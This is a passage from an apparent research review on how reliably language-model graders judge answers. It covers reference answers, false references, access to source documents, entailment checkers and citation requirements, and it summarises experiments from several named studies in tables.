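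The largest improvement on MMLU-Pro came when the grader had answered the question correctly itself and the candidate answer was wrong. In these cases, graders scored between 0.46 and 0.75 in the ordinary condition and between 0.78 and 0.97 with their own answer as a reference. Lin and colleagues call these F1 scores, but F1 as they define it is meaningless for a set with no correct answers, so the figures are probably plain accuracy. If so, graders passed 25–54% of these wrong answers in the ordinary condition and 3–22% with the reference.

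When the grader's own answer was wrong, using it as a reference made the grader's judgement worse, because the grader would fail correct answers that differed from its own. On MMLU-Pro, self-written references helped once the grader could answer more than half the questions correctly, though Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

This experiment resembles the anchoring test proposed earlier, in which a weaker anchor should reduce false passes even when the grader's own answer is wrong. Judgement got worse in those cases, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the grader's knowledge. However, false passes could have fallen slightly even though overall judgement in those cases declined.

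A simplified model shows what a self-written reference does to the two pass rates. Suppose the grader does nothing except compare the candidate's answer with its own. It answers a share g of the questions correctly, and when both it and the candidate are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability s. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, then

true pass rate = g

false pass rate = (1 − g) × s

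With g = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the grader passes only 9% of wrong answers even though it isn't especially knowledgeable, but it also passes only 70% of correct ones. Real models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so both pass rates would be higher than these.

The model may also explain why the graders' own references had mixed effects in the study by Krumdick and colleagues. On questions the graders had answered wrongly, these references slightly raised agreement for four of the five graders when they marked one response at a time, but lowered it for all five when they compared pairs. GPT-4o's agreement on pairs fell from 0.28 to 0.14. Many single responses to hard questions are wrong, so a grader that rejects whatever differs from its own wrong answer will often be right by luck. Each pair contained one correct response, which a wrong reference would contradict.

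Self-written references cause another problem when a model grades its own work. The model's mistake appears in both the response and the reference, so the two match. Krumdick and colleagues found that self-written references increased graders' bias towards their own responses compared with having no reference.

### The same answers with and without a reference

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders of the kind developers use to reward models in training. It contains 1,000 reasoning questions with known answers, each paired with one correct and one wrong response. Human annotators labelled the responses. Because half the responses are correct, a grader's accuracy equals its balanced accuracy.

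| Grader | Accuracy without a reference | Accuracy with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.2% | 93.8% |

The reference answer removed four-fifths of Qwen3-32B's errors. Qwen3-4B with references did much better than Qwen3-235B-A22B without them, although the larger model has nearly 60 times as many parameters. The Llama models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B was still not far above chance even with the reference, so a grader needs some ability to compare a response with the reference answer.

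In many of the remaining errors, graders rejected a correct answer because it was written in a different form from the reference, such as a list in another order or an unsimplified algebraic expression. GPT-4o graded 97% of whole-number answers correctly but only 78% of equations. Math-verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, graded 67% of the whole set correctly.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong graders had split three to two. Of these, 709 were wrong, so a grader that rejected every response would score 70.9%. With references, GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.7%. The best graders reached 87.9%, although the paper's text gives the highest score as 72.4%.

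Llama-3.3-70B made 453 errors on this set. Only 291 responses were correct, so even if it rejected every one of them, it must also have passed at least 162 wrong responses despite being given the right answer, assuming it always returned a verdict. That is at least 23% of the wrong responses. Its rate on ordinary work should be lower, because it was one of the five graders whose disagreements determined what went into the set.

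Yan and colleagues left out proofs and open-ended questions, for which a single reference is a weaker guide. A reference summary, for example, shows only one acceptable way to summarise an article, so a grader may need the article too.

### False passes with a correct reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives a cleaner measure of false passes. The questions came from four datasets: NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), SciQ (school science), PopQA (mostly questions about people) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). Each question had two references, the original and a false one, and a short candidate answer to match each. Thirteen graders marked every combination of reference and answer.

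The table shows how often six of the graders passed a false but plausible answer when they had the correct reference. The rates are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Grader | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.1% | 53.5% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 16.5% | 30.6% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 16.0% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
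| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A correct reference almost eliminated false passes for the best graders but not for the weaker ones. On SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B passed more than half of the wrong answers even though it only had to detect that two short answers differed.

These answers were probably easier to grade than ordinary ones, because the researchers had another model write each one around a single false fact. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, GPT-4o graded answers that GPT-4 had produced in the normal way, and it passed 17.9% of the plainly worded wrong ones despite having references. Graders given a correct reference have even passed responses with no content.

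The answers in Lee and colleagues' test also came without reasoning, so the low rates don't show that a reference protects a grader from persuasive reasoning. Many of the responses in *No Free Labels* and *VerifyBench* did include reasoning, but neither team graded the same wrong answers with the reasoning removed. A direct test would give the grader each wrong answer with and without its reasoning, and with and without a reference. If references work as intended, adding the reasoning should make little difference when the grader has a reference.

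### Whether graders follow the reference

Lee and colleagues mainly studied how graders behave when a reference contradicts the model's stored knowledge. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The researchers replaced the original reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, a name taken from another question. The instructions then require the grader to pass "Bing Russell" and fail "Shere Khan".

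The researchers swapped references in two main ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, as in this example, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. They kept only false references that none of the 13 graders accepted as true.

With the original references, the seven graders below were 94% to 99% accurate on NQ-Open. The table shows their results after a random swap. A grader that always followed the reference would have 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

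| Grader | Passed answers that matched the false reference | Passed true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 74.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 96.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 98.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 7.4% |

When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched it and most true answers that contradicted it, as though an answer had to agree with the reference and also be true. The small Qwen3 model with thinking made the opposite error, most clearly on SciQ. There it passed 92.7% of answers that matched the false reference and 76.0% of true answers that contradicted it, as though meeting either condition were enough.

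The second habit could cause false passes in ordinary use. If a grader accepts any answer that agrees with its own, it may pass a wrong answer that matches its own mistake, even when given the correct reference. Lee and colleagues took questions where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference and replaced the reference with the grader's answer. Graders were about as accurate with the replacement as with the original.

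Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that graders do well when the reference fits their beliefs. It also suggests that graders usually accept correction on questions they get wrong, consistent with the large benefit Krumdick and colleagues found on such questions. Graders may hold these mistaken beliefs only weakly. In other tests, they resisted a false reference more when it named a famous person than an obscure one, and more when the question concerned a stable fact than a fast-changing one.

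Larger models weren't reliably better at following the reference. On NQ-Open, random swaps lowered accuracy by 30 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and by 24 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Models trained to reason before answering did much better. Accuracy fell by 29 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B but by 7 for the thinking version.

The paper's conclusion that this is a fundamental limitation of model-based graders seems too strong, because GPT-5 was largely unaffected. Its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

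### Prompts that did not fix the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the grading prompt, all with GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the false reference replaced the original one.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random swap | NQ-Open, plausible swap | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
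| Told to rely only on the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Shown examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason step by step | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Explicitly telling the grader to rely on the reference helped in every case, but large losses remained. Step-by-step reasoning helped when the false reference was plausible and hurt when it was absurd. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into an incorrect one. In all of them, GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, the grader reasoned that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, so it marked the candidate answer wrong.

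GPT-4o was among the graders that did worst with false references, so these results don't show how the prompts would affect other graders. The thinking models succeeded, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. A grader's success may depend on whether it uses reasoning to apply the instructions or to answer the question again.

### When a grader should overrule its reference

A grader's refusal to accept Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is understandable, since a human marker who found that in an answer key would probably suspect a misprint. Lee and colleagues accept that some of their swaps look implausible but argue that a grader should still follow explicit instructions to mark against the reference.

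Following the reference makes sense when the operator has authority over what counts as correct or has better information than the grader. A fact may have changed since the grader's training, or the right answer may depend on the country. Some datasets use counterfactual answers to test whether a candidate can reason from a text that contradicts common knowledge. If the grader overrules the reference in these cases, its grades no longer measure what the operator meant to test.

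For an operator who wants to know whether answers are true, a reference is only evidence, and it can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues edited one reference so that it confused annuities with individual retirement accounts, and told the graders in the prompt that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o still pointed out the confusion and passed the candidate's accurate answer. This was a failure by Lee and colleagues' standard, but it was the right verdict for this operator. GPT-4o was the only one of the five graders to do this, and most of the passes that graders gave against a wrong reference were mistakes.

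Overruling the reference improves accuracy only if the grader is right more often than the reference when they disagree. Suppose that 5% of the references are wrong, the grader answers 80% of the questions correctly, and their errors are independent. The grader is right and the reference wrong on 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of questions, while the reference is right and the grader wrong on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. A grader that always overruled the reference would therefore be wrong in most of these disagreements. If 15 of 40 references were faulty, as in MT-Bench's original set, the figures would be 30% and 12.5%, and the same grader would usually be right to overrule.

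An operator rarely knows these rates in advance, but the disagreements can help reveal them. Krumdick and colleagues told their human analysts to mark every response as if the reference were correct and to record separately any error they found in the reference. A model-based grader could follow the same rule, with a person checking the references it flags. In the triangle example, it would fail the candidate that answered 3 but report that the three points don't lie on a line. The operator could then correct the reference and regrade the answers.

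## When does a grader need the source documents and not just a reference answer?

A reference answer works well when a question has one right answer, but many tasks don't have one. Two summaries of an article can both be accurate and have hardly a sentence in common. An assistant's reply may be wrong only because of something in a document it had to use. A model needs at least some of the source material to grade outputs like these.

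### What the output cannot reveal

The assistant that said it couldn't determine the cost of a second floor was wrong because one of its passages gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. If the passages had said nothing about cost, the same reply would have been right. A grader that sees only the reply gets identical text in both cases, so it has to treat them alike. If it passes the text with probability q, its true pass rate and its false pass rate are both q, and

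balanced accuracy = (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5

A more capable grader may have a different q, but the result is still chance. Kumar and colleagues relate this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no processing can recover information the input doesn't contain.

They also state what a grader would need. Let w be the source material, h(w) whatever the grader receives of it, and a(y, w) the correct verdict on an output y. The grader has enough if, for every output y,

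h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′)

Two sets of source material should look the same to the grader only if they call for the same verdict on every output. An operator can therefore shorten the source material, as long as the cuts keep everything needed to tell a right output from a wrong one.

A grader without the source documents can still use its own knowledge to reject some wrong outputs, such as a false statement about a famous event. Suppose it rejects a share d of the wrong outputs this way without rejecting any correct ones, and can't tell the remaining wrong outputs from correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is then at most (1 + d) / 2, so a grader that catches a fifth of the wrong outputs this way can't exceed 0.6. General knowledge is also a poor guide to what a particular document says, because the document may leave out a well-known fact or contradict it.

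Checking the output for internal contradictions doesn't solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues tried this on RAGTruth, the collection of human-annotated answers that includes the second-floor example. The grader raised fewer false alarms, but the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The answers were internally consistent but contradicted their sources.

### The same grader with and without the source

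To measure how much the source helps, Kumar and colleagues had a grader check the same outputs with and without the source material, keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same. They used seven public datasets covering answers based on retrieved passages, news summaries, translations, dialogue, instruction following, factual claims and arithmetic. They used the arithmetic set only to test what happens when a system revises its work on a grader's advice.

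Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the grading. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also graded RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 sets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Opus costs 10 times as much as Gemini per output token and about 17 times as much per input token.

On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the three graders had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive grader did far worse without the document than any of the three did with it. We calculate from the published figures that the document raised the share of supported claims Gemini passed from 57% to 85% and lowered the share of unsupported claims it passed from 42% to 26%. Gemini therefore got better at telling the two apart, and didn't just become stricter or more lenient.

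On RAGTruth, the graders had to quote the text that was wrong. The F1 scores below combine the share of marked errors a grader found with the share of its quoted text that was wrong.

| Grader | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that what a grader is given matters more than which grader it is. That is true of the LLM-AggreFact results, but the RAGTruth results are less clear. A better grader couldn't make up for a missing source, but once all three graders had the source, replacing Gemini with Opus raised F1 by 0.140, almost as much as giving Gemini the source had.

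The source helped much less on some tasks. It raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and both gains could be due to chance. In translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the grader found fell by 7 and 11 percentage points, respectively, when it was given the English. Kumar and colleagues suggest that, in languages the grader handles less well, the English text drew its attention to whether the translation kept the meaning.

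Before scoring the results, they also sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for the error lies. For errors detectable entirely from the output, such as bad grammar, giving the grader the source lowered the share it found by 10 points on average. For errors that depended entirely on something outside the output, it raised the share by 21 points. This pattern fits the theory, although it weakens somewhat without the German and Russian translations.

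The study is a preprint by three people at a company, Hosho, and most of its experiments ran only once with one grader. The researchers recorded numerical predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the threshold they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they made the predictions. The predictions about the benefit of the source on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth met their thresholds, but most attempts to derive exact quantities from theory failed.

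Some results also depend on a small language model that judged whether a grader's complaint matched an error people had marked. Under that model's generous matching rule, access to the source raised the share of RAGTruth errors that Gemini found from 65% to 91%, but under a stricter rule based on overlapping quotations, the share fell from 95% to 92%. The LLM-AggreFact scores and the F1 scores above don't depend on this matching.

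### A reference summary

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a human-written summary can replace a long article when a model checks other summaries of that article. They used 310 machine-written news summaries from the FRANK dataset, in which people had labelled each sentence as correct or wrong. Gemini checked the summaries with the article, with a correct reference summary, with both and with neither. We converted the published rates into pass rates.

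| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences passed | Wrong sentences passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 7% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 15% | 5% | 0.552 |
| Article | 69% | 16% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 30% | 7% | 0.618 |

Giving the grader the reference summary alone was no better than giving it nothing. Adding the summary to the article erased about three-quarters of the gain in balanced accuracy from the article alone. Two further runs gave nearly the same results.

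Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a bridge, that the bridge will cost £4 million and that work starts in May. The reference summary gives the approval and the cost, and the candidate's summary gives the approval and the starting date. The candidate is right, but the reference doesn't mention the date. An article in which work starts in June could have the same reference summary, so the reference doesn't give the grader enough information to tell whether "May" is correct.

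This explains why the reference is a poor substitute for the article, but not why it did harm when the grader had both. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the grader relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one.

Without the article, the grader failed four out of five correct sentences, and it passed fewer wrong ones than it did with the article. Its instructions listed types of error to look for, and a complaint in any one of three attempts counted against a sentence, which probably encouraged false alarms. So a missing source can make a grader too harsh, not just too lenient as in the second-floor case.

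### A single correct answer

The result differed for questions with one right answer. Kumar and colleagues used 500 questions from HaluEval, each paired with a correct answer and a made-up one. The source was a short text containing the relevant facts. These rates are also converted from the published ones.

| Material shown with the answer | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Balanced accuracy |
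|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46% | 17% | 0.645 |
| Nothing | 80% | 22% | 0.790 |
| Question and source | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Question and reference answer | 96% | 12% | 0.919 |

Grading was more accurate with the reference answer than with the source. With both, Gemini's balanced accuracy was about 0.90, so adding the reference to the source helped rather than hurt. A reference answer is complete when a question has one right answer, whereas a reference summary leaves out many true facts about the article.

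The table makes the reference look somewhat better than it is. The correct answers in the test were the reference answers, so the grader could recognise them by their wording. The rates for wrong answers are a fairer comparison, and the reference led by only three percentage points on those. Kumar and colleagues ran this test after their planned experiments and had made no prediction about it.

When it had no source, Gemini did better without the question than with it, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the question prompted Gemini to generate its own answer, which it then used as a reference, rejecting correct answers. The instructions also differed slightly, so the question may not explain the whole change. But compared with the better of the two conditions without a source, the source added only 0.062 to balanced accuracy, not 0.207.

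### Reference translations

Like a summary, a translation can have many acceptable versions. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) uses the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," in which "his" could mean either man. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's proposal, a translation that keeps the ambiguity doesn't match the reference but is still faithful to the original.

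Researchers tested three automatic metrics that score a translation using both the original text and a reference. These metrics are models trained specifically for this task, so they are only a rough parallel to a general-purpose grader. For each of 6,902 good translations, the researchers replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated sentence. COMET's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the original replaced and to 0.45 with the reference replaced, a drop about ten times as large. Replacing the reference also had the greater effect on XCOMET-XXL, by a factor of 1.50, and on MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, by a factor of 1.34. For MetricX, however, the two replacements had about equal effects when the translation was out of English.

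This supports the suspicion that a reference can lead a grader to neglect the source. But in ordinary use the reference and the source mean nearly the same thing, so a metric that relies on the reference will often reach the right score anyway. Gain and colleagues also cite contrary evidence for language models. A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues found that references consistently improved the models' grading of translations, while the source was sometimes unhelpful or even harmful. So the result for news summaries may not apply to every task with many acceptable outputs.

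### Using a reference only to check coverage

An operator may still want a reference answer for open-ended work, because source documents don't show what a complete answer should include. Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *FindLink*, use the reference only for this purpose. Their benchmark consists of questions about what published studies of gastrointestinal cancers support, and the grader receives both the evidence and a reference answer. They tell the grader that the reference "identifies requested content and omissions but is not evidence for factual truth".

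Suppose the reference answer names a finding and an experiment that nobody has yet done. An answer that omits the experiment loses marks for being incomplete. If the answer also claims that a drug prolongs survival, the grader has to check the studies for support. It shouldn't accept or reject that claim based only on whether the reference mentions it.

Wei and colleagues compared the grader with three human reviewers on 24 questions. The grader's and reviewers' average scores for 12 systems correlated at 0.958, where 1 is perfect, but some averages were far apart. Hunyuan-7B received 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the grader. Wei and colleagues did not test a grader without the rule about references, so we don't know how much the rule contributed. Adding the rule to the news-summary experiment would be a good test, since the grader there did worse with both the article and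 a reference than with the article alone.

### How much of the source, and which parts

Long documents are expensive to process, so an operator may want to show the grader only the relevant passages. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 166 RAGTruth answers. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three source sentences most similar to it. The selected sentences made up 11% of the source text. They also tried showing the grader everything except those sentences.

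| Source text shown | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The most relevant 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything else | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with all of it |

The grader found 98% as many errors with only the selected sentences as it did with the whole source, and 94% as many with everything except those sentences. The false alarms are more informative, because a grader can find many errors simply by flagging a lot of text. Compared with the whole source, false alarms rose by about a tenth when the grader had only the selected sentences and nearly tripled when it had only the rest. The selected sentences seem to have contained most of the useful evidence, though they led to too many false alarms to meet the researchers' target.

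Showing the grader only the sentences closest to each claim didn't help with the long documents in HaluEval; balanced accuracy went from 0.692 to 0.680. Asking the grader to restate the document before giving its verdict lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

Selected passages can also fail to show that something is absent from a document. If a reply says that a report gives no price, one passage with a price proves it wrong, but to confirm the claim, the grader must have the whole report or trust that the search would have found any price in it.

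Choosing the wrong document is worse than choosing too much text. In another RAGTruth test, Kumar and colleagues gave the grader the source for a different item of the same kind and length. The results with 10 irrelevant documents come from the same test:

| Source shown | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
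| Right source | 92.3% | 7.5 |
| Right source with 10 irrelevant documents | 87.3% | Not reported |

When given the wrong source, the grader flagged more of the text and caught some real errors by chance. Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right one was among them. An operator who isn't sure which document an answer relied on may therefore do better to include several candidates than to pick one.

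One comparison varied the question, the source and the instructions. The source accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors, while instructions that listed specific requirements for what counts as an error removed the most false alarms. Requiring a citation for every complaint also reduced false alarms, as the next section discusses.

### Checking with an entailment model

An entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, can grade a source-based answer and is much smaller than a large language model. Kumar and colleagues used one to compare each claim in an answer with the sentences of its source. They then linked the claims, evidence and requirements in a graph and looked for patterns such as claims that have no support or conflict with the source.

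The graph matters because the entailment model did badly by itself. On RAGTruth, it found only 64% of the marked errors when it compared pairs of sentences. Its median score for how well a claim followed from the source was 0.986 for false claims, barely below the 0.995 for claims in error-free answers.

On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the errors and Gemini found 91.5%. The graph raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer and Gemini raised 7.5, which is too many in both cases for an operator who fails an answer whenever the grader reports an error.

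The method fails when the output paraphrases its source. Suppose an article says that a firm "shed 400 posts" and the summary says that it "cut hundreds of jobs". The meaning is the same, but the entailment model may find no sentence that supports the summary's claim. On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, the graph flagged 96% of the wrong summaries and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. On LLM-AggreFact it reached 0.621, below the 0.750 published for a small model that other researchers trained for fact-checking.

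### How well graders check claims when they have the source

That trained model comes from *MiniCheck* (2024), which also introduced LLM-AggreFact. The model was trained on difficult generated examples that require checking several facts in one sentence against several sentences of a document. It performed about as well as GPT-4 at 1/400 of the cost. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), specialised checkers were still slightly ahead of GPT-4 on a set of news summaries.

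*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with 12 general language models on 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. The measure was macro F1, which averages separate scores for supported and unsupported claims.

They first had to deal with errors in the human labels. Of the 1,749 claims, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. In one case, the right label depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. Removing the ambiguous claims and correcting the labels raised the score of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck's score rose less, from 73.4 to 81.2, which put o1 ahead.

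The correction process may have favoured the language models. The researchers inspected a label only if at least one of four language models disagreed with it and gave reasons that other graders approved. They left those four models out of the ranking, but any wrong label that all four accepted would have gone uncorrected. Still, the label errors they found suggest that some of the apparent mistakes by Kumar and colleagues' graders on LLM-AggreFact were mistakes in the labels.

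o1 did best overall, with a score of 88.7 when its prompt included nine worked examples. Its lead over MiniCheck came mainly from claims that required more reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. On Hover, where the checker has to combine several facts, the scores were 85.3 and 74.9. Seo and colleagues then trained their own 8-billion-parameter checker. Adding examples that required several steps of reasoning raised its score from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover.

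Some errors remained even though every checker in this comparison had the source, particularly when a checker had to combine several pieces of evidence. There was no comparison without the source, so the scores don't show how much it helped.

Long answers are also hard to grade because one answer can contain many claims. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) tests whether a model can write a long response that stays within a supplied document. The benchmark has 1,719 examples with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and its first version combined the verdicts of three graders, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version, for which the developers kept the same tasks but updated the graders after testing several models and grading prompts on 320 private examples.

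A response can reach an unsupported conclusion even when every factual statement in it has support. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with three findings: a compound lowers the level of a protein in cells, the protein is associated with more severe disease, and blocking the protein helps mice under certain conditions. A grader could trace each finding to a published study and still have no evidence that the compound would help patients. It also has to check whether the studies' conditions are compatible and whether the findings together justify the treatment.

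## Does making a grader cite its evidence improve its verdicts?

A grader can overlook the relevant passage even when it has the source documents, so operators often tell it to cite evidence for its verdict. They hope this will make it search the documents and reject a fluent argument if it finds nothing to quote.

So far, simply asking graders for quotations or sources has changed their verdicts very little. Stricter requirements have changed them more, for better or worse depending mainly on what the grader can still see when it decides.

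### Four requirements

An evidence record is a list of quotations and notes that a grader writes before giving its verdict. Asking for one is different from asking for an explanation, and both differ from making the grader decide from its notes alone.

| Requirement | What the grader has to do | What it can see when it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Give reasons for its verdict | Everything |
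| Quotation | Support its reasons with quoted passages in the same reply | Everything |
| Record first | Finish an evidence record, then give a verdict based on it | Everything |
| Record only | Write an evidence record and pass it to a separate call, which decides | Only the record |

When a grader writes its quotations and verdict in one reply, putting the quotations first doesn't show that it chose them before reaching the verdict. A reasoning model may settle on a verdict in its hidden thinking and then pick quotations that support it.

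### Quotations in the same reply

In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested the effect of requiring a grader that already explains its reasoning to quote evidence as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets of human preferences. In the standard protocol, the grader explained its reasoning and chose answer A, answer B or a tie. In the structured protocol, it also had to list its criteria and quote evidence from both answers before choosing.

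The quotations made almost no difference. Claude's agreement with people rose from 75.3% to 76.0%, and GPT-5's fell from 75.8% to 75.6%. Both changes could be due to chance. Both models reasoned before they replied, so they may have looked for evidence anyway.

A grader can agree with people's preferences and still be wrong. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tests false passes more directly. It studies models that search the web, but one of its tasks is close to grading because the model has to decide whether a claim is accurate. In one experiment, three open models checked 50 claims about footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026. Each claim named the player's former club, so accepting it was a false pass.

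Depending on the test, the models had no evidence, a list of search results they could open, or the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The table shows how many false claims each model accepted, first without and then with a request to cite sources. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25/50 → 24/50 | 14/50 → 13/50 | 0/50 → 0/50 |
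| gpt-oss-20b | 5/30 → 5/26 | 11/47 → 13/48 | 1/50 → 0/47 |
| qwen3-8b | 1/50 → 3/50 | 16/49 → 16/50 | 8/49 → 12/49 |

Asking for sources didn't reduce the false pass rate across the three models. With search results, the rate was 28% with or without the request. Having the page in the prompt lowered it to 6% without the request and 8% with it. The test is small, and it contains no true claims, so we can't tell whether the request affected the true pass rate.

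A citation may add little because a model can cite a page it hasn't opened. Gemma never opened a page in this experiment. In another test, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, had to check whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes and cited PayPal's website. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO five months earlier.

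Asking a model for a source can also lead it to cite one for a false claim. In one comparison by Walters and colleagues, models asked to add a citation supporting an outdated statement did so in 48 of 311 replies (calculated from the published counts). The task's answer format had no "cannot verify" option.

### A citation for every complaint

Kumar and colleagues got a small benefit from a more specific requirement. They numbered the sentences of each source and told Gemini 2.5 Flash to cite one for every error it reported. On 166 RAGTruth answers, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Gemini found almost the same share of the marked errors, 92.2% compared with 92.7% before.

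False alarms fell 14%, from about 111 to 95, but the researchers had predicted a drop of at least 25%. These counts come from a single run in which only 33 answers were error-free. The researchers introduced the numbering and the citation rule together, so either could have caused the improvement. Gemini still raised nearly three false alarms per error-free answer.

When Gemini instead received ready-made evidence, in the form of the entailment model's graph of claims and evidence as text, it found 97.9% of the errors but raised 18.4 false alarms per error-free answer. A grader can evidently mistake the possible problems it is given for real ones.

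Gemini had to cite a sentence to report an error, but it could pass an answer without citing anything. This rule suits a grader that reports too many errors, but it could make a grader that passes persuasive wrong answers more lenient, because it makes rejection harder. To reduce false passes, an operator would need to require support for each claim the grader accepts, as *VeriCUA* does by not counting an agent's own statements as proof.

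### An evidence record before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested whether an evidence record keeps irrelevant labels from influencing graders' verdicts. Five graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries with the same meaning but different wording, so neither should have been clearly better.

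The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older program that extracts sentences. They also swapped the labels and replaced them with credible-looking badges that carried no information. When one model had written both summaries, even the labels described as "true" were inaccurate.

The graders used three protocols. In one, they gave a verdict and a short explanation. In another, the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The protocol with an evidence record, called Proof-Before-Preference, had several steps:

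1. The grader wrote notes on each of the four criteria, quoting the document or the summaries.
2. It treated the notes as fixed and added no new evidence.
3. It scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
4. It combined the scores into a verdict and justified the verdict from the notes.

To measure stability, the researchers had each grader give a verdict with the labels swapped, then revealed the true labels. The middle columns show how often the verdict changed. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the grader using an evidence record picked a winner at all under the swapped labels.

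| Grader | Changed, direct verdict | Changed, criteria first | Changed, record first | Picked a winner, record first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% | 12.5% |
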